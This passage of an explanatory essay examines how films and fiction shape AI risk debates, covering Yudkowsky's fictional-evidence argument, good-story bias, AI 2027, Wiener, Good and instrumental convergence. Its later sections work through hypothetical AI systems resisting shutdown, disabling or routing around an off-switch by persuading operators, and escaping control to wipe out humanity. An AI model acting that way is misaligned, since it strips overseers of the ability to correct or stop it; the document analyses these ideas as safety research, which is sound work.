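AI researchers were mostly unimpressed. Weld told the Motion Picture Association that it was far-fetched to expect an AI to develop free will and try to hurt people, and that he would worry more about biotechnology or an asteroid. He thought people who predict doom tend to imagine AI as a single general ability like a human mind, when computers are much better at some things than others. His colleague Hannaneh Hajishirzi did not think AI would turn evil, and said no AI would be able to act against its designers for at least 25 years. Her second claim now looks wrong, given what developers reported in 2026. Carlos Guestrin, also at the University of Washington, told TheWrap that he was very optimistic and wanted the drama kept on the screen.

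Other writers mainly used the film to explain how machines learn. In Live Science's *How Real-Life AI Rivals 'Ultron'*, the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith described how a program can learn from rewards, but didn't mention danger. The science communicator Nina Nesseth reassured readers of The Mary Sue's *Sci-Fi Science* that a real Ultron would need great advances in grip, vision, weapons and sturdy hardware. Her reassurance applies only to a physical robot, not to the patient, bodiless AI that worried Godwin.

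Journalists could also link the same debate to a different film. At a discussion in Washington, Stuart Russell explained that a system with slightly different goals from ours might outthink us and avoid being switched off. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech said it was too early to worry. Neither argument depended on *Ex Machina*, but Medill, a student news service, opened its report with the film.

### Whether the film changed anyone's mind

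No expert is known to have formed or changed a view of AI risk because of *Age of Ultron*. Bostrom's book, the warnings from Hawking and Musk, and the open letter all came before the film's release, so it could not have inspired them. They did not inspire Whedon to choose Ultron either, because he had wanted to use the character before he directed the first *Avengers* film.

The film may well have affected some of the people who saw it later, including students who have since become researchers. The 2015 articles could not have shown this. They reported scientists' views on whether Ultron was realistic, which a scientist can give without having seen the film or thought about its effect on them.

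Older stories may have had more influence. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) argued in a lecture that science fiction helped motivate the revival of the idea of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. He also traced the idea to Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good. Bostrom found it bizarre that people kept bringing up novels and films in discussions of the future of machine intelligence.

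Bostrom's allies thought that fiction had influenced the sceptics instead. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle criticised the worries about superintelligence, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that both had mistaken Bostrom's case for an "evil robot panic". The reply is partisan and can't show where the mistake came from, but someone who has seen many films about evil robots could plausibly mistake a new argument for a familiar story. Etzioni called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), and such a label makes it easy to dismiss the fear without discussing goals.

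The following year, specialists had a more substantial argument about survey data. Etzioni (2016) wrote in MIT Technology Review that the evidence did not support predictions of superintelligence in the foreseeable future. In his survey of AI researchers, 67.5% had said it was more than 25 years away. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that he had asked only about timing, not danger. Russell was worried even though he had taken part in the survey and given the same answer as the majority.

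James Barrat, a documentary maker who had written a book about the dangers of AI, was the only person in the 2015 coverage to describe a personal connection between such films and his views on the technology. He told the Motion Picture Association that he was interested to see Ultron, but that his concerns about real AI had "kind of ruined that genre for me".

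## Why a story is not evidence, and what it can be good for

Like Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky grew tired of hearing about films. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found that people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI. He called the mistake behind this "generalization from fictional evidence", treating an invented story as if it were an observed case. He first used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, and made the full argument in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

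### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thought *Terminator* fans treated the film more like the history of another planet. They didn't believe its events would happen on Earth. As he pointed out, they didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. But when told to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they ask whether that led to nuclear war in the film. That war never happened anywhere, so it can't show how building such an AI tends to turn out.

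Yudkowsky once made the same mistake himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has such a connection but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending a person who didn't exist. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that knowing a lot about a subject doesn't prevent the mistake.

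Part of Yudkowsky's case is that a forecaster who doesn't know what will happen can spread probability over several outcomes, while a novelist has to choose one. To show how badly the two mix, he wrote a parody in which a hero entering an alien spacecraft has a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword, a 20% probability of carrying an iron crowbar and a 45% probability of carrying a black discus. In a normal story, the hero would simply carry the sword. The author also has to invent dozens of other details, and a short label such as "the *Matrix* scenario" makes all of them seem like a single idea.

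He also argued that the hardest part of answering an open question is finding the possibilities that deserve attention. He measured this in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds on a possibility. A scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* might need 100 bits, enough to pick one item out of 2<sup>100</sup>. Someone with 98 bits would have narrowed the field to about four possibilities and would be nearly finished. Starting with the question of whether AI will put people in capsules skips the evidence needed to get that far. Nobody can count the possible futures, so the numbers are only an illustration, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

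A film can set the terms of a discussion even for people who reject it. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which left out every future that nobody had filmed. *The Matrix* made people think about armies and who would win, so they were less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or whether there would be a fight at all if one side were far more intelligent.

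### Good-story bias

Yudkowsky took one of his examples from *Existential Risks* (2002), in which Bostrom asked readers when they had last seen a film where humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and nobody to replace it. Such an ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes fight off robot warriors, but it would be dull to watch. Bostrom reasoned that if films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overrate the scenarios that make good stories. He called this good-story bias and suggested giving dull hypotheses more credence and dramatic ones less.

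Bostrom thought the correction would shift probability towards dangers that are hard to turn into a film, and might even raise the total probability of an existential disaster, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. His own example has little plot for a film. People ask a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. People sometimes use the same idea to argue nearly the opposite, that AI risk is exaggerated because it is exciting.

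The bias remains a hypothesis, though. Bostrom began with "suppose", and he admitted that the evidence on how people misjudge risks was ambiguous. One study he cited found that the public overestimated many common health risks, while another found the data consistent with fairly rational estimates. He also warned against assuming that mistakes about personal risks carry over to the end of the world. Even if the bias exists, nobody knows its size, so nobody can say how far to correct for it, and dullness alone would still not make a scenario likely.

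### How a story nobody believes can change a judgement

Yudkowsky backed up his worry about films with experiments in which glimpsing a single word affected people's later judgements. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce many experiments like these, so the worry needs better support.

Drezner used the availability heuristic to explain why people compare real AI with films. Events that people have seen on screen come to mind easily, so people tend to overestimate how likely they are, and most people can picture the Terminator. The political scientist Isabella Hermann, in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* ("Artificial intelligence in science fiction"), cites a German survey in which 76% of respondents knew its name. This shows that the Terminator is familiar, but not that it affected anyone's estimate of AI risk.

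Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, but people often judge that they are when the combination makes a better story. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some of the people at a forecasting conference how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break was. The second group gave the higher probability. Most of the participants were professional analysts, so the fallacy isn't limited to lay people.

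A third explanation is narrative transportation, in which a reader or viewer becomes so absorbed in a story that the invented world partly replaces the real one. Psychologists who study it think people first accept a statement as true and need some effort to reject it afterwards. An absorbed reader is unlikely to make that effort, or to remember clearly where the statement came from.

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested how long a story's effects on readers' beliefs last. They gave 58 people in Cologne a 19-page story about a kidnapping and gave another 23 an unrelated story. The characters in the kidnapping story made 16 factual claims in passing, half of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Some readers rated statements about these subjects on a nine-point scale immediately, and the rest two weeks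 later. On the subjects where the story was wrong, readers who answered immediately endorsed the truth 0.34 points less than the comparison group, and those who answered two weeks later endorsed it 0.61 points less. People who enjoyed thinking hard were no less affected.

Appel and Richter suggested that readers forget that a claim came from a story before they forget the claim itself, but they didn't test this explanation directly. If they are right, a film's minor assumptions may affect viewers' beliefs more than its plot does. A viewer of *Terminator 2* who never expects a war with robots could still come to believe that an AI becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware.

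One small experiment is weak support for that conclusion, and a later review supports it only partly. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a story with a factual message, nearly all of them about health. The stories were slightly more persuasive, by 0.14 of a standard deviation at first and 0.16 at follow-up, which came two months later on average. The advantage lasted, but the increase between the two measurements was too small to distinguish from chance. For beliefs alone, leaving out attitudes and intentions, the review found no clear advantage at either point.

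This doesn't refute Appel and Richter, who compared their story with one on an unrelated subject. A made-up story that changed beliefs only as much as a health leaflet would still have more influence than fiction should. But it does mean we shouldn't assume that a film's influence keeps growing for years. None of these studies was about AI, although other researchers have run experiments with stories and films about robots.

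### Two calculations

Simple arithmetic shows how much a detailed story can mislead. The table divides a plot like Skynet's into five steps and gives each a 70% chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened. The 70% figure is invented and probably too high.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A government gives an AI system control of its weapons | 70% | 70% |
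| The system develops a goal that its makers did not intend | 70% | 49% |
| Its operators notice and try to switch it off | 70% | 34% |
| The system prevents them | 70% | 24% |
| It attacks people with the weapons | 70% | 17% |

Every step is more likely than not, but the whole story has only about a 17% chance of coming true. It may still feel more likely than the general claim that an AI system will one day do terrible harm, because each step explains the next. This is the conjunction fallacy again. The general claim covers this story and every other way an AI system could do terrible harm, so it can't be less likely than the story.

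The same multiplication can make a real danger look negligible, since anyone can divide an event into enough steps to make it seem improbable. The 17% is the chance of one route to disaster. If there were three unrelated routes, each equally likely, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 42%. So someone who shows that the Skynet story is unlikely has shown very little about AI risk in general.

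The other calculation is how much a film's existence should change somebody's mind. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, then learns that a studio has made a film about it. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the person also needs to know how likely the studio would be to make the film if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not.

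New probability = (0.10 × chance of the film if the danger is real) ÷ (0.10 × chance of the film if it is real + 0.90 × chance of the film if it is not)

Studios make films about killer robots because people buy tickets, so a film like this may be equally likely whether or not the danger is real. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If the chance of the film being made is 0.90 either way, the probability of danger given the film is 0.09 ÷ 0.90, which is still 10%. But real danger might make the film slightly more likely, because worried scientists talk to screenwriters. If the chance of the film is 0.90 when the danger is real and 0.85 when it isn't, the probability of danger rises to 0.09 ÷ 0.855, or about 10.5%.

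Having many such films adds less evidence than their number suggests, because studios copy earlier successes. A tenth film about a robot uprising is mostly a result of the first nine making money. Ten films would raise the probability to about 16% only if each counted as separate evidence of this strength.

The formula also rules out the opposite mistake of dismissing a danger because it sounds like a film. A film should lower the estimate only if studios are more likely to make it when the danger is not real, and there is no obvious reason why they would be. *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly virus that spreads around the world, gave nobody a reason to think a pandemic less likely, and Covid-19 appeared eight years later.

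A more careful sceptic might say that films explain why the experts are worried. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, writes of the "fictional origins" of AI as an existential risk and blames literal readings of fiction for real damage. Suppose someone raised their estimate of the risk from 10% to 20% because an expert was worried, then learned that the expert's only reason was a film. They should go back to 10%, but no lower, because a belief with a bad origin can still be true. If the expert also has an argument, such as instrumental convergence, people can judge that argument without knowing where the expert's concern came from.

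### What stories are good for

A story can't show that something is likely, but it can show that a general claim is false. Someone who believes that a few sensible rules would keep any robot safe can learn from Asimov's "Runaround" that sensible rules can cancel each other out. The events never happened, but the reader can still check the reasoning. Games can do the same. *Universal Paperclips* takes the player through a thought experiment about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, however foolish it seems to people.

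Yudkowsky objected to using films even as a starting point, and thought the worst effect of other people's stories was that they stop us using our own imagination. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post from a few months later, discussed a complaint that futurists such as Yudkowsky had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. The complaint has some merit. If the hardest step is finding possibilities worth considering, someone who finds one in a novel has gained something, as long as they then look for real evidence. The harm comes when they stop at the novel or ignore possibilities that no novelist has written about.

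Hermann questions whether science fiction is about technology at all. In *Terminator won't save us* (2018), a post for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, she wrote that film robots express human desires and fears and often stand for people society treats as outsiders. She argued that the AI has to be almighty or magical to serve such stories, which is one reason she thinks the films distract from the problems of real systems. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024), she treats Skynet as a metaphor for oppressive governments that nobody can oppose. Her best example is the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*, in which an AI system replaces the human world government of Aldous Huxley's novel. She is fairly sure that a new film of Kafka's *The Trial* would turn the court into an inscrutable AI.

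On this view, complaining that Skynet is technically unrealistic misses the point, like complaining that the animals in *Animal Farm* can't really talk. This is a good defence of the films, but it works less well when Hermann extends it to real warnings about AI, which she suggests people can also read as metaphors for science that has escaped human control. A researcher who says that a system may resist being switched off is making a claim about that system that is either true or false.

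Other defenders want to use fiction for planning. Finn (2025) argues in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* that people are bad at statistics and at thinking about complex risks but have a natural ability to handle stories. This is a reason for caution as much as for enthusiasm, since it also explains why a good story can persuade people more than a good statistic. As a sensible safeguard, Finn's project has experts write non-fiction responses to its stories about the near future. For *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) analysed almost 100 recent works of science fiction and interviewed technologists and writers to identify themes that matter for AI policy in the near future.

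Avin (2024) gives the most balanced assessment in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of the tools people use to think about what AI might bring. He credits fiction with unbridled imagination and with being fairly open to anyone who wants to take part, but lists four weaknesses. Writers need to entertain to earn a living. They are under pressure to give AI a body. The most popular works get most of the attention, so many groups' perspectives hardly count. And nobody holds writers accountable for misleading people about the future, since critics and audiences don't judge them on that.

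Avin doesn't think the alternatives are reliable either. Experts who write about the future of AI from within one discipline argue well but predict poorly. Surveys show what people think but not why, and trends in data can change without warning. He therefore recommends a mixture of tools and thinks people have neglected role-play, in which participants act as governments or companies and respond to each other's decisions. Unlike a novelist's characters, players can refuse to do what the plot needs. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) described a game of this kind that they had tried at more than 30 events, with three to 70 participants each. They called the preliminary findings promising, but they were judging their own game, and a lively discussion doesn't show that the game produces accurate forecasts.

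### *AI 2027* and other written scenarios

Some forecasters now present their predictions as stories. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI systems that speed up AI research. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the developers race ahead and lose control of the AI and one in which they slow down and keep control.

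*AI 2027* answers some of the objections to fiction. It was an attempt to predict events, so its content depended on what its authors believed. They also published separate research on computing power, timing and the likely goals of AI systems, and ran about two dozen role-play exercises. Nobody expected the screenwriters of *Terminator 2* to account for the date in their film when it passed, but other people can check the dated predictions in *AI 2027* and hold its authors to them.

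The scenario is still a long chain of specific events, with far more than five steps, so the arithmetic in the table applies to it too. Its authors didn't claim otherwise. They described 2027 as the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches people at most mental work, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A reader absorbed in the story could easily forget this, especially with the year in the title. Spies, a leaked memo and a close committee vote also make the story much more exciting than twenty years of slow and confusing progress would be, so good-story bias is a fair concern. The supporting research is a better guide to how probable the scenario is, and the story is useful as an illustration of that research.

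The story does help in another way, because someone who has to say what happens each month will notice gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument, such as what a government does after a rival steals its best AI system. In the worse of its two endings, the AI systems release biological weapons that spread unnoticed and kill almost everyone, without the kind of war that heroes win in Hollywood films.

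## Fiction in the writings of researchers who warned of machine danger

People were turning arguments about dangerous machines into stories long before *AI 2027*. The best-known early case began as *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press in Christchurch by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand. He wrote it in June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He compared the shrinking of clocks into watches to the way some early animals had given way to smaller descendants, with human use taking the place of natural selection. People were therefore "creating our own successors" and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, but he still called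 for the destruction of every machine.

Butler got the idea for the letter from biology and from watching machinery improve, and only later turned it into fiction. The letter has no plot, and its machines don't rebel. In a preface to *Erewhon*, the novel he published in 1872, he recalled that he had rewritten and enlarged the letter in 1865. The novel's narrator visits a country that has destroyed its advanced machines, and he translates the treatise that persuaded people to do it. In *The Book of the Machines*, the first of the chapters about the treatise, its writer fears "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine. In *The Machines*, the last of those chapters, he rejects with horror the hopeful view that human bondage would come too gradually for anyone to resent it. An opponent replies that machines are only extra limbs, a position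 Butler had also argued in another letter to The Press in 1865.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. In his *Preface to Second Edition*, he denied that he was laughing at Darwin, but he described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name. Later writers who treated Butler as a prophet were relying on reasoning that he himself had called specious. His conclusion could still be right, but a comparison between watches and reptiles is not enough to support it.

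### Turing and Wiener

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*". Turing mentions the novel to illustrate the outcome, after giving reasons that are not Butler's, and his argument would be the same without it. In another passage from 1951, quoted by Wilks, Turing mentioned no story. He warned that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", people would feel greatly humbled as a species.

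Stories play a larger part in Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The paper starts with an existing program that played draughts. The program gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement. Between games, it used its record to adjust the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had written the learning method but had not chosen the strategy.

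Wiener warned that machines may act too fast for people to understand what is happening and step in, and that they may pursue a goal that only resembles what people want. He illustrated the first danger with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. He illustrated the second with W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

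Wiener also gave an example of each danger that involved no magic. A bottle factory set to maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production months earlier. A machine trained on war games could win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory didn't match what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. The factory and the war game support that conclusion without the tales. He also listed the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights* among stories about literal-minded magic, but that tale doesn't fit, because the genie has vowed to kill the man who frees it.

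In his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener made a stronger claim for stories. He wrote that legends, myths and literature hold the "accumulated common sense of humanity" about the dangers of sorcery, in a passage quoted in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (Musa Giuliano, 2020). This treats the tales as a kind of evidence, which is hard to justify because nobody has experience of magic going wrong. At most, the tales preserve people's experience of making careless requests to each other. But Wiener's case didn't depend on the legends, because he repeated the war game example in the same book.

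### Good, Minsky and the making of *2001*

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, described an "explosion" of machine intelligence in a 1959 report. A good enough machine could design a better one, and the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. The version of the argument that people still cite is in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile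 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good then remarked that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, and that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He credited novelists with noticing the problem but didn't say he had learned of it from them. He also mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good treated this as a serious objection and replied that a machine could improve itself gradually instead.

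Good opened the paper, which was not mainly a warning, by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early (quoted on organism.earth). By 1998, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", according to an autobiographical note that Barrat quotes in his book. He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

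Stanley Kubrick consulted both Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, while making *2001*. In Clarke's novel, they are the scientists who showed in the 1980s how neural networks could be generated automatically. Good's paper came out three years before the film, so HAL can't have inspired it. If anything, the experts influenced the film. A resemblance between HAL and something in a later paper on AI risk may only mean that both drew on the same researchers.

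### Vinge as a novelist and a computer scientist

Vernor Vinge, whose novel *Marooned in Realtime* misled Yudkowsky, also taught computer science. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He built on Good's work but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

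Vinge also suggested that science-fiction writers "felt the first concrete impact" of the change. More and more of those trying to write specific stories about what technology may do found that they couldn't see past the arrival of minds greater than their own. Among the writers discussed here, Vinge comes closest to treating fiction as a source of the idea, though he emphasized the experience of trying to write it. That experience is poor evidence about when superhuman minds will arrive, because a world run by them would be just as hard to describe if it were a thousand years away.

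The origin of the word "singularity" is disputed. Musa Giuliano credits Vinge with coining it, while Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose remark about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history appeared in print in 1958. Von Neumann was discussing the speed of technological progress, not writing fiction.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell

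By the 2000s, people who warned about AI were trying hard to distance themselves from science fiction. The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) wrote that it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". It dismissed the idea of robots that come to resent their low status, and saw the danger as AI systems taking scarce resources that people need to survive. But Musa Giuliano quotes the investor Peter Thiel, a major supporter of the institute, as writing that if people lose the bet on powerful AI, "Skynet substitutes us out of existence".

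Eden, who had co-edited a 2013 collection of essays on the singularity, reported that most of the contributors who discussed the risks explicitly rejected the idea of a robot uprising. Critics often attacked film plots anyway, and some attributed those plots to writers who had disowned them. Eden was defending his own side of the dispute. He still thought some science fiction had greatly helped people to understand AI's behaviour and its risks.

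Of these researchers, Yudkowsky most clearly acknowledged a debt to a novel, despite his warnings about fictional evidence. In 2004, he proposed that an advanced AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, without anyone fixing in advance what that was. According to Musa Giuliano, Yudkowsky named Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) as the starting point for the thinking that led to this proposal. He also used two novellas to illustrate results that such a plan should avoid. In one, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, an AI's moral programming breaks down in conditions its designer had not foreseen.

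The safety researcher Kaj Sotala wondered whether this broke Yudkowsky's own rule. It probably didn't, because Yudkowsky had chosen the novellas to show how a plan could fail, as "Runaround" does for simple rules. *Diaspora* did help to produce an idea, but the idea was a proposed remedy, and Yudkowsky was already worried about the danger when he thought of it.

Bostrom and Russell mostly use very short stories. Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build their nests. Most of them set off to find an owl egg before any of them has worked out how to tame an owl. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell used King Midas, who asks for everything he touches to turn to gold and then can't eat. Russell also draws on Wiener, and has often quoted his sentence about the purpose put into the machine. Both writers picked stories that fitted arguments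 they already had, and neither offers his story as evidence.

### Films and invented scenarios for general readers

Russell had used a Hollywood film differently in a May 2014 article for *The Independent*, written with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They began with *Transcendence*, a newly released film in which a dying AI researcher has his mind copied into a computer. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but that doing so could be humanity's worst mistake ever. Without relying on the film, they argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine that reached that level could improve itself as Good had described.

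The film gave the article a topical opening and an attitude to argue against. The four scientists then told a story of their own, in which an advanced alien civilization sends a message that it will arrive in a few decades. They asked whether people would reply that they would leave the lights on. The comparison makes complacency look foolish, but it assumes that powerful AI is as certain to arrive as the aliens, which a sceptic would dispute.

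The Center for AI Safety used *WALL-E* to illustrate enfeeblement, though readers can follow the Center's definition without having seen the film. Its passengers live on a spaceship in floating chairs while robots do everything for them. The ship's autopilot also tries to stop them from returning to Earth, because of a centuries-old order. The Center left out this more dramatic part and used the dull, gradual one, which good-story bias would lead people to neglect.

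In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, put a long fictional scenario in the middle of a non-fiction book. A company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control and eventually wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that the real events would be different. They compare the problem to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can predict that you will lose but not which moves will beat you.

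That is a reasonable defence of the scenario, and it means that one implausible step in Sable's plan doesn't refute the book. But as with *AI 2027*, the support has to come from outside the story, here from the chapters arguing that AI systems will be far more capable than people and will have goals their makers didn't intend. Readers seem likely to remember Sable better than those chapters, even though the story is the weaker part of the book.

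Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opened a long essay of January 2026 with a scene from *Contact* (1997) in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Later in the essay, he criticized some of the most prominent warnings of 2023 and 2024 for using language that reminded people of religion or science fiction. He took a phrase and a question from *Contact*, but not a picture of the danger, because the film has no rogue AI.

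### The case for a debt to myth and religion

Musa Giuliano argues that the influence of stories goes beyond the references in these texts, and that myths, religion and science fiction have inspired AI researchers and changed how likely particular futures seem to them. Wiener called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem, the clay servant that a rabbi of Prague brings to life in Jewish legend. A programmer, like a magician, must get every word right. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci argues that popular books on AI have adopted the categories of Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, including the promise of a transformed life afterwards.

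The parallels are real, but people who used the same images of magic disagreed about the danger. Allen Newell, who helped write two of the earliest AI programs, called computing "the technology of enchantment" and hoped it would build an enchanted land. He thought warnings like Wiener's were exaggerated. Their disagreement suggests that the language of magic did not determine what researchers believed.

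Musa Giuliano cites research by Brian Lancaster, who found that the early golem stories had neither a servant nor any danger of its getting out of control. Those elements were added later, as attitudes to science changed, so at least part of the legend may have come from worries about science rather than caused them. Several AI researchers, including Minsky, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that their families claimed descent from the rabbi of Prague, but they doubted that this had influenced them much.

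Documents only partly show how fiction influenced these researchers. Turing and Wiener both mentioned Butler, so they knew of his predictions. *2001* came out after Good's paper, so it did not inspire it. But a text can't show what its writer would have believed without a particular story, and writers don't list everything they have read. Good's 1959 description of an intelligence explosion doesn't credit fiction, but he had probably read some science fiction by then, since he recommended taking it seriously six years later.

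Resemblance between two texts is even weaker evidence of influence. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes the "strong overlap" between Wiener's article and the forum's discussions of AI risk. The forum's members may have absorbed Wiener's ideas through other writers or reached the same conclusions independently. Novelists can also influence people outside their fiction. According to Musa Giuliano, Barrat began interviewing AI researchers about the danger after hearing the elderly Arthur C. Clarke worry that machines would supersede humanity.

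Musa Giuliano doesn't think the religious parallels refute the warnings. He considers the joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks" a handy way to avoid thinking about the issue. People can judge an argument without knowing where it came from, so the useful test is whether any of its premises depends on a story.

### Whether instrumental convergence needs a story

Instrumental convergence is a good argument to test because its conclusion sounds so much like a film. Stephen Omohundro set out a version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In a passage that Musa Giuliano quotes, Omohundro claimed that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off", copy itself to other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom named the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and listed five things that would help with a wide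 range of goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and gaining resources.

| Premise | Reason to accept it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal | Developers want systems that complete long tasks without help | A system might follow habits from its training and pursue no goal consistently |
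| Staying on, keeping its goal and gaining resources would serve that goal | A system that is off can't finish its task, and money and computers are useful for nearly anything | A short, limited task leaves little to gain |
| The system can work this out and act on it | More capable systems understand their own situation better | The system may lack the ability, or the access to do anything about it |
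| Nothing else in its goal or its design outweighs the gain | It is hard to specify everything that people care about | Designers may find a way to make the system accept being switched off |

If all four premises hold, the system has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire more resources than its makers intended. A catastrophe would also require that people be unable to stop it. None of the premises relies on events in a novel or film. The second is mostly reasoning about means and ends, and the others are testable claims about real systems.

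Omohundro's chess robot is in a sense a small piece of fiction too, as someone who agrees with Musa Giuliano might object, but the argument doesn't depend on the details. Russell makes the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so "if you're dead". The story of *2001* depends much more on the details of HAL's mission.

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose the chess robot cares only about winning and would win 90% of its games if it stayed on. There is a 10% chance that its operator will switch it off during a game, which counts as a loss, so its overall chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If disabling the switch takes a little time and lowers its chance of winning from 90% to 88%, the robot still wins more often by disabling it.

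The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. If the designers penalize tampering with the switch as much as a 20-point drop in the chance of winning, disabling it is worth only as much as a 68% chance, and the robot leaves it alone. But the designers have to define tampering, and a definition that covers only touching the switch would miss a robot that persuades the operator to go home early.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell and colleagues at Berkeley suggested a better solution, making the machine unsure what people want. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Acting at once gains 2 points on average, and switching itself off gains none. But if the robot waits, and its owner allows the action if it is good and otherwise switches the robot off, the average gain is 6 points, so the robot has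 a reason to keep the switch working.

This depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner chose at random, waiting would be worth only 1 point on average, and the robot would do better to ignore the switch.

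## What AI researchers say about their reading and viewing

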